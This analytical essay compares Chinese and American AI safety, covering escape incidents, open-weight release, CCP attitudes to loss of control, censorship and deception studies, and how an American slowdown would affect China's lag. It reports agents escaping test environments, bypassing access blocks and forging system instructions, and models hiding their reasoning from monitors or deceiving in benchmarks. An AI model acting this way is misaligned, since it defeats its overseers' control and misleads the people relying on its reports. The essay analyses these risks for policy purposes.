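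Poor practice at OpenAI helped cause the attack. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI's agents first got out through an internal tool for installing software, which the company had allowed to connect to the internet. He adds that OpenAI identified reward hacking as a primary reason for the attack. Researchers have known about reward hacking for at least a decade. In 2016, an OpenAI team that included Amodei trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

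The American models were also better at hacking, which could help a model break out. In their July tests, the British and American institutes used a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable completed it six and seven times in ten. In another test, based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models were able to run any code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 was unable to do so in any.

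A less capable agent may try to escape just as often but fail. DeepSeek has reported that after it denied one of its models access to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the model got in by another route. The same model tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Z.ai and Xiaomi have also described agents going online to look for answers. Moonshot said that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems because more capable agents "explore more aggressively".

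In September Alibaba published a comparison of its Qwen3.8 with models from Z.ai, OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the test environment to find answers, and Qwen3.8 tried as well. The researchers didn't measure whether any of these attempts succeeded.

Colville found no Chinese paper that described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or attacking an outside company. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report a newer case that comes close, in which Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute but didn't try to break into other companies' websites. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) quotes a researcher who found the model "very good at following a goal by any means necessary" and lacking the guardrails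 to stop it from cheating or escaping.

Openness probably explains some of the difference too. Neither country's national law requires developers to tell the public about such incidents, but Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious ones to the authorities, who can keep them secret. Z.ai took down its public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

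The public didn't depend entirely on OpenAI's candour to learn of the attack, because Hugging Face revealed it before OpenAI published its account. A foreign company attacked by a Chinese AI agent could also go public if it traced the attack to its source. A Chinese company would find that much harder.

The lack of a known Chinese case is therefore weak evidence that there have been no serious incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese developers have had two and that each had a 30 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that neither became public is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent.

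All three explanations have some support, and together they make the incidents poor evidence that American companies are more careless than Chinese ones. The incidents are much better evidence that even the most careful companies can't yet reliably contain their agents. Chinese developers use similar training methods and report the same kind of cheating, so as their models improve, they will probably have similar accidents.

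### What open-weight release adds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models but keep the weights private, so they can watch for abuse, ban users, fix a faulty safeguard or withdraw a model. Chinese companies have often published the weights of their best models, and they can't do any of this once others have copies.

Anyone with the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing, or edit out the parts that make it refuse. Someone could do this even if Z.ai trained its next model to refuse every dangerous request. CAISI tested only what people could achieve with prompts, so it warns that its results for GLM-5.2 are a lower bound on misuse. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, sees the growing popularity of these models as a sign of how limited developers' safeguards are.

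In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. It also warned that ordinary tests may miss differences in how these models behave.

Open-weight models also limit how long American precautions can work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. If an American company restricts a dangerous ability to trusted customers, the rest of the world may be able to download something similar about four months later. The delay is still useful because it lets the trusted customers repair their software first.

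Openly releasing an AGI would also raise the risk of losing control of it. Even if the developer were careful, thousands of other people could run the system without monitoring it, give it harmful goals or remove its safety training. A small risk from each group could add up to a large one. For example, if 500 groups each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a takeover, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 39 percent. These numbers are invented, and rival AGIs might keep each other in check.

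Publishing weights also has advantages. Outside researchers can examine a model without asking permission, which is how CAISI tested DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on its own servers. Publishing also rules out the exclusive access that could make a coup possible, so someone who fears a coup more than an accident could reasonably prefer open release.

American companies also publish model weights. OpenAI has done so for some smaller models, and Nvidia has for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the most vulnerable model in Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions. The instructions succeeded against it 94.3 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for the best models, two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

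Chinese companies are also becoming more cautious about what they publish. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models. Before publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Most of these changes followed the Ministry of Commerce's draft export rules, which would ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The rules would also almost certainly require a licence for an AGI, so the Chinese government, rather than the company that built it, would probably decide whether to publish it.

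## Does the CCP intend to keep advanced AI under control, and can that intention be trusted?

China's leading developers rely on their government to deal with the gravest dangers of AI, so a Chinese AGI would be about as safe as the CCP made it. Party leaders say that AI must stay under human control. Whether anyone should trust that assurance depends on five questions. Do they mean it? Are they worried about AI that escapes human control, or only about AI that departs from the Party line? Would they hear about a problem in time? Would they act on it? Would they still act if America were pressing ahead?

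The CCP probably does intend to keep advanced AI under control, and since 2025 Chinese officials have written and talked about loss of control as well as politics. It is less clear that this intention can be trusted, because officials have strong reasons to hide bad news and the party fears losing power to a rival with better AI as well as to AI itself.

### Why a party obsessed with power might be careful

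The CCP could want to control AI for entirely selfish reasons. Victor Shih, who studies China's political elite at the University of California San Diego, argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, that the Party's strongest instinct is to preserve its power, even if people die or the economy grows more slowly for a few years. On AI, he pointed to a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who oversees science and technology. As Shih paraphrased it, Ding said China had to invest in AI but couldn't go all out without knowing what the brakes were.

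Shih expects the Party to place people in government agencies and companies to stop an AI if necessary. He told Patel he was "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters could already pull the plug, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can. He is inferring this from how the Party treats other companies, which is weaker evidence than a report from inside DeepSeek.

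If Shih is right, the people who think worst of the CCP have the most reason to trust its intention to keep advanced AI under control. The Party doesn't tolerate independent trade unions, and it would be even less willing to tolerate machines smarter than its leaders. A dictator doesn't need to care about humanity to oppose a machine that would replace him, and his self-interest may last longer than another leader's good intentions.

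But American presidents and company heads don't want machines to replace them either. People build risky systems because they think the risk is small or worth taking, and a dictator can make that mistake as easily as a chief executive can. Self-interest also protects the Party only from an AI that it recognises as a threat. The Party might find it very hard to resist a misaligned system that pretended to be loyal. Software that could watch every official and spot disloyalty would be very useful to a dictator, and he would want to give it access to everything.

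Shih's examples are also mostly about people. He says the leaders fear that someone, perhaps even a Party insider, will use AI to take power from the Party. When Patel asked what would make the team at DeepSeek shut a model down, Shih imagined one producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could remove it. A team watching for such material might not notice a coding agent copying itself to another server.

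Others doubt that the leaders mean what they say. In a discussion that DMMF started on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who had spent almost a decade around China called its talk of safe AGI "sour grapes". The commenter argued that China was nowhere near building anything significant, so it gave up nothing by promising restraint, and predicted that if China were closer to AGI, it would instead promise to lead the world into a prosperous future.

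China is now much closer to the frontier, and the prediction was half right. In July 2026, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and celebrated the opening of a new international AI organisation in Shanghai. But he also talked about loss of control more than before. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, discussing the speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, thinks Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged, and took it more seriously as the models approached the frontier. The sour-grapes theory predicts the opposite. Lu adds that a country that wants to lead on global rules needs to address shared fears, so the new tone could also be opportunism.

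### What Chinese officials mean by control

In April 2025, Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's leadership body of about two dozen people. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, which introduces a translation of the state media summary, notes that he stressed the importance of achieving superiority in AI. He also called for new laws and for monitoring the risks.

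The most detailed Chinese statement on loss of control came out that September, when two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Experts from Alibaba, Huawei and leading research institutes helped write it. The framework lists the danger that AI could seek power and compete with humans for control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to an appendix where loss of control comes first in a list of principles. The framework calls for a control system that ensures "humans retain the final decision-making authority" and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

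A circuit breaker is a sensible precaution against today's systems, but it would do less against an AGI that had already copied itself elsewhere or persuaded the operator that nothing was wrong. Still, these measures are hard to explain as censorship, because they let a human take back the final decision from a machine, and a censor only needs to block text.

The framework isn't binding, and it might be mainly for show. An expert quoted in China Daily presents it as a response to international ideas such as trustworthy AI, and the agencies published an English translation. But Sheehan and Singer think the main audience is domestic. The agencies released it during China's own Cybersecurity Week rather than at the United Nations the following week. The government has also followed it with work on standards, which it wouldn't need to do if it only wanted to impress foreigners. The first version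 led to a draft system of technical standards within four months, and ten days after the second came out, one of the agencies invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

Xi then addressed the subject himself in his keynote to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which state media published as *Full text* (Xi, 2026). He called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and for officials to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

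Rebecca Arcesati, another of DigiChina's specialists, believes this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control over AI specifically. In January, he had raised similar fears about new technologies in general at a Politburo study session (CSIS, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, 2026). Chinese officials have long said they want AI to be "controllable", but that can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. "Loss of control" is harder to read in those ways.

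Arcesati still isn't sure that Xi worries about alignment in the way safety researchers do. The day before Xi's speech, the Party's top theory journal published an essay that seemed to treat human control as preserving people's judgement and power in general. That view could reflect a concern about people relying too much on AI, such as students who let a chatbot do their homework.

### What the law makes companies do

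China's binding AI rules still mostly govern what models output. Measures that took effect in August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Under a technical standard from 2024, a company must keep a list of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it gets in a test. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these, so a company can't pass by making a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.

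The 2023 measures don't apply to a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public. That exemption makes sense for censorship, since nobody outside the company can read what the model writes, but much less sense for AGI, which could be dangerous before its release.

But Chinese officials are now used to examining models before release, and companies are used to changing them on request. If Beijing decided to require tests for loss of control, it could add them to a system that already works. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than America does. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another of DigiChina's specialists, expects more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

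*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how political training changes DeepSeek-R1's behaviour. It compared the model's written reasoning with the answers it gives users on 99 subjects that Chinese censors often target. In nearly every case, more of the relevant keywords appeared in the reasoning than in the answer. The model would mention a protest or a criticism of Xi in its reasoning, then leave it out of the answer.

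*Steering the CensorShip* (2025) studies smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. On politically sensitive prompts, one skipped this step about 60 percent of the time and another about 75 percent, though they rarely skipped it on other prompts. After skipping it, the models often still answered instead of refusing. The researchers also thought DeepSeek had put more effort into preventing politically sensitive answers than unsafe or unethical ones.

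This matters for control because developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. They can still catch a model that writes down what it's hiding, but they have much less evidence if training has taught it to skip the reasoning whenever a subject is dangerous.

### Does censorship teach models to deceive?

Some people fear that Chinese developers are training their models to lie. A model trained to hide facts about the Tiananmen Square massacre might become better at hiding other things, including its own goals.

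Training a model to conceal things from its users could plausibly make it misbehave in other ways. In 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o to put security flaws into code without telling the user, and the model began to recommend harmful acts in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class, which suggests that the concealment caused it. A chatbot that knows about a protest and quietly leaves it out is closer to the GPT-4o experiment than one that openly says the subject is beyond its scope, as American models do when someone asks how to make methamphetamine.

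If political censorship made models generally deceptive, Chinese models should deceive more than American ones. One comparison of open-weight models found the reverse. Z.ai's GLM-5 was deceptive 14.5 percent of the time, compared with 46.77 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 58.65 percent for gpt-oss-20b. But those two were the only American models in the comparison. OpenAI had released them about six months before GLM-5, and they were far from its best models.

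Later tests gave conflicting results. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a monitoring system flagged 8 to 15 percent of responses from a model labelled OSS, apparently one of the same OpenAI models, and 52 to 64 percent of DeepSeek-R1's. *Four Bridges* (2026) ran each model 49 times in a game with several AI players. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested tool-using software agents under pressure, and a typical deception was claiming that an unfinished action had succeeded. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) used software development tasks and distinguished active from passive deception.

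| Test | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidently Deceptive* | DeepSeek-R1 52–64% | OSS 8–15% |
| *Four Bridges* | GLM-5.2 78% | GPT-5.6 Sol 90%, Luna 49%, Terra 6% |
| *AgentDecept* | GLM 5.3 FlashX 14% | GPT-5.6 Sol 15% |
| *SWE-DeceptionBench*, passive | Kimi K2.6 99% | GPT-5.5 44%, Claude Opus 4.8 0% |

These figures show no national pattern. Deception rates for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 range from 6 to 90 percent in the same game. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 90 percent of its games but only 15 percent of its jobs as an agent. In AgentDecept, the most deceptive model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In SWE-DeceptionBench, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rate of active deception, at 91 percent, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest, at 2.5 percent.

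Even within one test, a model's honesty ranking may change with the conditions. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine models on the same kinds of work with and without an incentive to deceive. The incentive made all nine more deceptive, and some that had looked honest became more deceptive than others that hadn't. *When Agents Lie* describes models that were perfectly honest in one game but broke nearly all their announced plans in another.

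All of these tests measure how often a model deceives, but the fear about censorship is partly that it makes models better at deceiving. A study that used LieCraft, a cooperative game in which some players have hidden roles, comes closer to measuring skill. Claude 3.7 was the best deceiver, followed by GPT-4o and then Qwen 2.5, the best of the Chinese models. If censorship does improve this skill, it didn't improve it enough to put the Chinese models ahead. But these models are old, and the American ones may have deceived better because they were more capable overall.

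Censorship could still be harmful. But Chinese and American models differ in size, data and training methods as well as politics, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of censorship. A proper test would be to train one of two copies of a model to conceal political facts, then see whether it lied more than the other copy about other subjects. For now, the claim that Chinese censorship produces deceptive AI is a reasonable hypothesis without good evidence.

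### Would bad news reach Beijing?

Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou finds that a model has been sabotaging its own safety tests. If she reports it, her manager may worry about the launch date. The city and the province may want to protect a company they have backed against rivals elsewhere, and a ministry may have promised Xi that everything is going well. If each of these four levels has a 70 percent chance of passing the warning on, the chance that it reaches the top is 0.7^4, or about 24 percent. The 70 percent figure is invented, but the example illustrates why the state would need a way for laboratories to report directly to the central leadership.

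China built something like this for infectious diseases. After local officials concealed the SARS outbreak in 2003, the government set up a system that let hospitals report cases straight to the national disease control centre. In Wuhan in late 2019, officials told hospitals to go through the local authorities instead.

The first warnings still reached the authorities. On 27 December, Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a different Wuhan hospital from the best-known whistleblower's, had her hospital report several strange cases of pneumonia to the district's disease control centre. National experts were in the city by 31 December. The province later gave Zhang an award.

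Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned his former classmates in a private chat group on 30 December. The police summoned him and made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. He died of COVID-19 in February. After widespread public anger, investigators from Beijing found that the reprimand had been improper, and the police apologised to his family.

Both doctors were right, but Zhang told the authorities and Li told other people. In China, it can be safe to report a problem to the authorities but not to the public. Similarly, Zhang Yongzhen, a scientist in Shanghai, released the virus's genome to the world on 11 January without permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification".

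Even upward reporting failed for a while. For more than a week in January, as local politicians held their annual meetings, Wuhan announced no new cases. On 14 January, the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that this was the most serious challenge since SARS. The public didn't learn that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. Three days later, the government locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

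An AI emergency might follow the same course. Beijing could learn of a problem within days, argue about it in secret for weeks, and then act with enormous force. Three weeks may be too long if the system can copy itself. Secrecy would also keep the warning from other countries whose developers were about to make the same mistake.

An engineer's warning could reach Xi and still achieve nothing if he had already decided that the project was safe. According to Shih, experts can brief Chinese leaders through many channels, and he has heard that Politburo members ask visiting lecturers real questions. But Xi now makes most big decisions in small groups whose other members rank below him, and nobody dares to debate him. Shih says officials who were slow to carry out policies Xi favored have lost their jobs.

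The zero-COVID policy illustrates this. Patel asked why nobody had changed course when officials were scrubbing airport runways. Shih blamed the Party's desire to preserve its power, the same motive that is supposed to make it careful with AI. That motive helped the leaders impose controls in 2020 and made them slow to lift them in 2022.

American companies suppress bad news too. Until May 2024, OpenAI could take back the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Journalists exposed the policy, employees protested, and the company dropped it. A Chinese employee in that position could appeal privately to the Party, but would take a much bigger risk than an American by going to a reporter.

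China also has less technical capacity to find subtle problems. Sheehan and Singer judge that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind America's. Party officials inside a company can stop a project, but they can't recognise a deceptive model without good tests and people who understand the results.

### Would the Party stop a project it wanted?

The Party has often damaged profitable industries to get what it wants. In July 2021, it banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, lost about 90 percent of its market value and dismissed 60,000 people. An American president who tried this would spend years in court. Xi could probably make Alibaba halt a training run tonight.

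High-speed rail is a better comparison than tutoring, which was never a source of national strength. The government regarded high-speed rail as proof of China's technological rise. In July 2011, two trains collided near Wenzhou and 40 people died. Workers buried part of the wreckage at the site, and censors told newspapers to drop the story. But people were furious, and within weeks the government had lowered train speeds and suspended approvals for new lines. Investigators later blamed a badly designed signalling system and poor management. The fastest trains returned to 350 kilometres an hour in 2017.

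So the Party did slow down a prestigious technology for safety, but only after a disaster, and at a time when no foreign country was about to overtake it with faster trains. An AGI project would have to stop before its worst accident, when officials could still tell themselves that the danger was theoretical.

People who think China is already willing to slow down on AI point to its refusal of American chips. Washington lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Chinese developers badly need computing power, but Beijing has so far turned the chips away. A government that put winning the race above everything else would have bought as many as it could.

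Beijing most likely refused the H200 because it wants a chip industry that America can't cut off. Companies that buy Nvidia chips buy fewer from Huawei, and Washington could ban sales again next year. The H200 is also well behind Nvidia's newest products. If Beijing wanted to slow its developers for safety, it would presumably also stop them from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The refusal shows that China's leaders will accept slower progress now to gain independence later. They might also accept it for safety, but the refusal isn't evidence that they would.

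Chinese authorities have also publicised court rulings that protect workers whose employers replaced them with AI. If a company can't dismiss people whose jobs AI can do, it has less reason to buy AI, and AI developers earn less. This is a surprising policy for a country in a desperate race, especially one with much less money than its rival. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in America and $12.4 billion in China. Even with another $56 billion, a high estimate of Chinese government funding, China's total is less than a quarter of the American private figure.

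But the Party has an obvious reason to protect jobs, because mass unemployment could threaten its rule. The rulings affect how businesses use AI and don't restrict how developers train it. Meanwhile, the government is promoting AI throughout the economy under its AI+ plan. The courts are slowing one effect of AI that the Party fears, but this is encouraging only if the Party comes to fear loss of control as much as unemployment.

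Beijing's draft export rules have a similar limit. They cover only what leaves the country, so a company could comply while building a far more dangerous system in China.

### Holding back while a rival advances

Self-preservation doesn't always favour caution. To use invented numbers, suppose Xi thought that pressing on with an AGI project carried a 10 percent chance of an AI takeover, but that stopping carried a 30 percent chance that an American AGI would bring down the Party. If he cared only about keeping power, he would press on. If the American threat fell to 5 percent, he would stop.

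Shih says competition with the United States is a very important objective for Xi personally, and that Xi wants to win. Xi's call in his July speech for AI that "gallops with both speed and stability" was not an offer to slow down. Sheehan and Singer conclude that Chinese officials still give development more weight than risk in what they say and do.

Chinese reactions to the American debate on slowing AI support the same conclusion. In September 2026, after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, Qi (2026) collected responses in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the state newspaper Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fear-mongering" would hamper good governance of AI. Amodei had given them some reason for suspicion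 by asking for tighter chip controls on China in the same essay.

State media comments don't reliably indicate what Xi would do if he saw a dangerous test result. He may well take loss of control more seriously than the Global Times does. But officials who hear safety warnings described as an American trick will find it harder to pass on a warning of their own.

### China's record on promises

An international agreement would make China's intentions more definite, so its record of keeping earlier agreements matters. China has been least reliable when a promise limited the Party's own power. In 1984, it agreed with Britain that Hong Kong would keep a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after the handover in 1997. In 2020, with 27 of those years left, Beijing imposed a national security law after huge protests in Hong Kong and soon crushed the opposition.

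America has abandoned important agreements as well. In 2018, President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. A promise from either country can fail, whether because American voters choose a new president or because the Chinese leader who made it changes his mind.

In 2015, Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions, though the decline had started a year before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that the US had also spied on foreign companies, including Huawei and Brazil's Petrobras. The US government says it doesn't pass such information to American businesses. Outsiders can't easily check either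 country's claims, because both the theft and the use of stolen information happen in secret.

China's record is better where others could measure what it was doing. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, countries had to stop producing the gas CFC-11 by 2010. A few years later, scientists found that emissions were rising again. They used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were illegally using the gas to make foam. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 most of the extra emissions had stopped.

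Chinese leaders probably didn't order the cheating, but their own inspectors missed it or kept quiet. Foreign scientists found it because the gas drifted across the sea. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the air, so other countries would need different ways to detect it.

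## If American developers slowed down, would China take the lead?

A Chinese promise to slow down would be hard to check, so American developers may have to decide whether to slow down alone. The usual argument against doing so is that China would overtake them. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that America is only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts".

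The best available estimates suggest that a six-month American pause would shorten America's lead over China by about three months. The lead would shrink by the full six months if China kept up its present pace, but Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones, so they would probably slow down too.

### What Amodei proposes

Much of the recent argument concerns Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for "pacing", or slowing the growth of AI models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His first reason is that AI has begun to help build its successors, which has sped up progress since the summer. His second is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the danger,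 provided companies spent the time on alignment.

Amodei would let companies keep training models, but he wants each frontier company to have outside evaluators working inside it with an employee's access, much as bank supervisors do. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

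Amodei's plan for China is mostly to hold it back. In *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik relays his essay's warning of "grave danger" from a Chinese lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown mustn't let Beijing overtake America and its allies. He backs limits on selling China chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). He believes these measures would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years.

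Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law for frontier companies but still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law's main limit on speed would bar companies, for the first 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

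Critics have attacked the essays from opposite sides. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with Trump, whose own answer, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, was "whoever wins AI wins". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes a congressman who wants to ban uncontrollable AI rather than slow it down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small.

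Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Sputnik, calls it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to cut off its chips. Trying to cut them off would certainly make cooperation harder to get. But if America could slow down without losing its lead, it could begin slowing down before China agreed to anything.

### How long is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk started from that figure in a December 2026 analysis of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months, CAISI estimated about eight months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and Asia Society puts it at only two to three.

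Epoch dates each model by its public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so the true American lead is probably longer than Epoch's estimate. ChinaTalk's guess is two months longer, or about nine months in all.

The American lead also varies by skill. China is closest in coding, which matters more than most skills because AI research is largely software work.

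For most of 2026 the Chinese companies seemed confident of catching up. In June, Elon Musk predicted that one of them would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, and the head of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long", according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. But by late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months.

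### Why slowing America would slow China

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader, where there is less wind. Distillation is the best-documented way they benefit from following American developers. A Chinese company sends an American model millions of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

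A follower has other advantages. American companies pay high prices for new training data and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell much more cheaply a few months later. Once an American company has shown that a technique works, others don't have to waste chips testing the alternatives. Ideas also spread through blog posts, gossip and spying.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation cuts America's lead over China by about 6.5 months. Its estimate starts from compute, the chips used to train and run AI. America's top developers have about 16 times as much as China's, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put America about 13 months ahead without distillation.

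Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so these figures imply that each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Distillation is therefore worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Subtracting 6.5 from 13 leaves 6.5 months, close to the gap Epoch observes. The match is encouraging but could be partly luck. IFP had little evidence, mainly from experiments such as DeepSeek's distillation of its R1 model into smaller ones. ChinaTalk says other researchers' estimates are broadly similar but vary a lot. Its author suspects that following America saves China more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only part of the benefit.

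Chinese developers would credit distillation with less of their progress. VOA reports that Moonshot told Chinese media Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. DeepSeek has also found impressive ways to save compute. But Epoch's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect companies with few chips to discover such savings faster than companies with many, which can run more experiments. American companies can also copy the Chinese discoveries. Nobody has seen how fast Chinese developers would advance without American models to learn from, so the 13-month figure remains a projection.

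### What a slowdown would cost

To see how much this dependence matters, suppose copying always closes half of the gap that China would have on its own. China would be 13 months behind without copying and is 6.5 months behind with it.

America could lose six months of progress by stopping for six months or by working at half speed for a year. In either case, China's own efforts, continuing as before, would bring it within 7 months of America. Copying would close half of that gap, leaving America 3.5 months ahead. Losing six months of progress would therefore shorten America's lead by three months.

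| American progress lost | Lead left if China doesn't depend on America | Lead left if copying closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 1.5 months | 5 months | 5.75 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 12 months | China leads by 5.5 months | 0.5 months |

The row for 1.5 months is roughly what would happen if every American developer matched Anthropic's six-week delay.

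Sacks is right that a slowdown shrinks America's lead, but on these assumptions the lead lasts twice as long as he would expect. It still runs out after 13 months of lost progress, because by then China has nothing left to copy. If copying closed only a quarter of the gap, losing six months of progress would shorten the lead by 4.5 months.

The table also shows why Amodei combines pacing with chip controls. He would like an extra year or two for alignment. Slowing down for one year would use up nearly the whole American lead, and slowing down for two would put China well ahead, unless something slowed China too.

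American companies could also slow down by limiting compute instead of stopping work for a time. If they agreed to use only half their chips, their advantage would fall from 16 times to 8 times. Losing that one doubling would shrink the gap from compute from 13 months to 9.75, and the lead after copying would be about 4.9 months. With a quarter of their chips, they would still be more than three months ahead. They would have to give up fifteen-sixteenths of their compute to lose the advantage entirely. ChinaTalk concludes that limits of this kind would remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

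This holds only if American compute keeps growing as fast as China's after the cut. A permanent freeze would let China catch up eventually.

### Holding back finished models

Companies could also keep training at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model. China can't easily distil a model that nobody outside the company can use. If American companies waited an extra six months, the models available for copying would be six months older. In the simple model, China would end up 9.5 months behind the best American systems instead of 6.5. But it would be only 3.5 months behind the best American models on sale, so it would appear to be catching up.

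ChinaTalk expects a smaller effect, with the true gap staying about the same or possibly widening. Ideas can leak or be stolen by spies before a release. The American companies would also lose sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese competitors.

Delaying releases protects the American lead but does less for safety than slowing development. Testers get longer to study each model, and criminals get access to it later. But the company trains the next model during the delay, so alignment researchers gain little time. The delay also lengthens the period of internal use, when an AI could still escape or a company head could misuse it.

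### What ordinary safety rules cost

Most safety laws require far less than a slowdown. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, test for dangers such as bioweapons, report the results and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Scott Alexander estimated the cost of safety laws in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

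Alexander estimates that such tests cost about $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train, or a tenth of a percent. People at AI companies told him the figure is closer to 1 percent because of delays and added complexity. He allows another 1 percent for future demands, such as outside audits. If America could otherwise train a model 10 times as big as China's, the combined 2 percent would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

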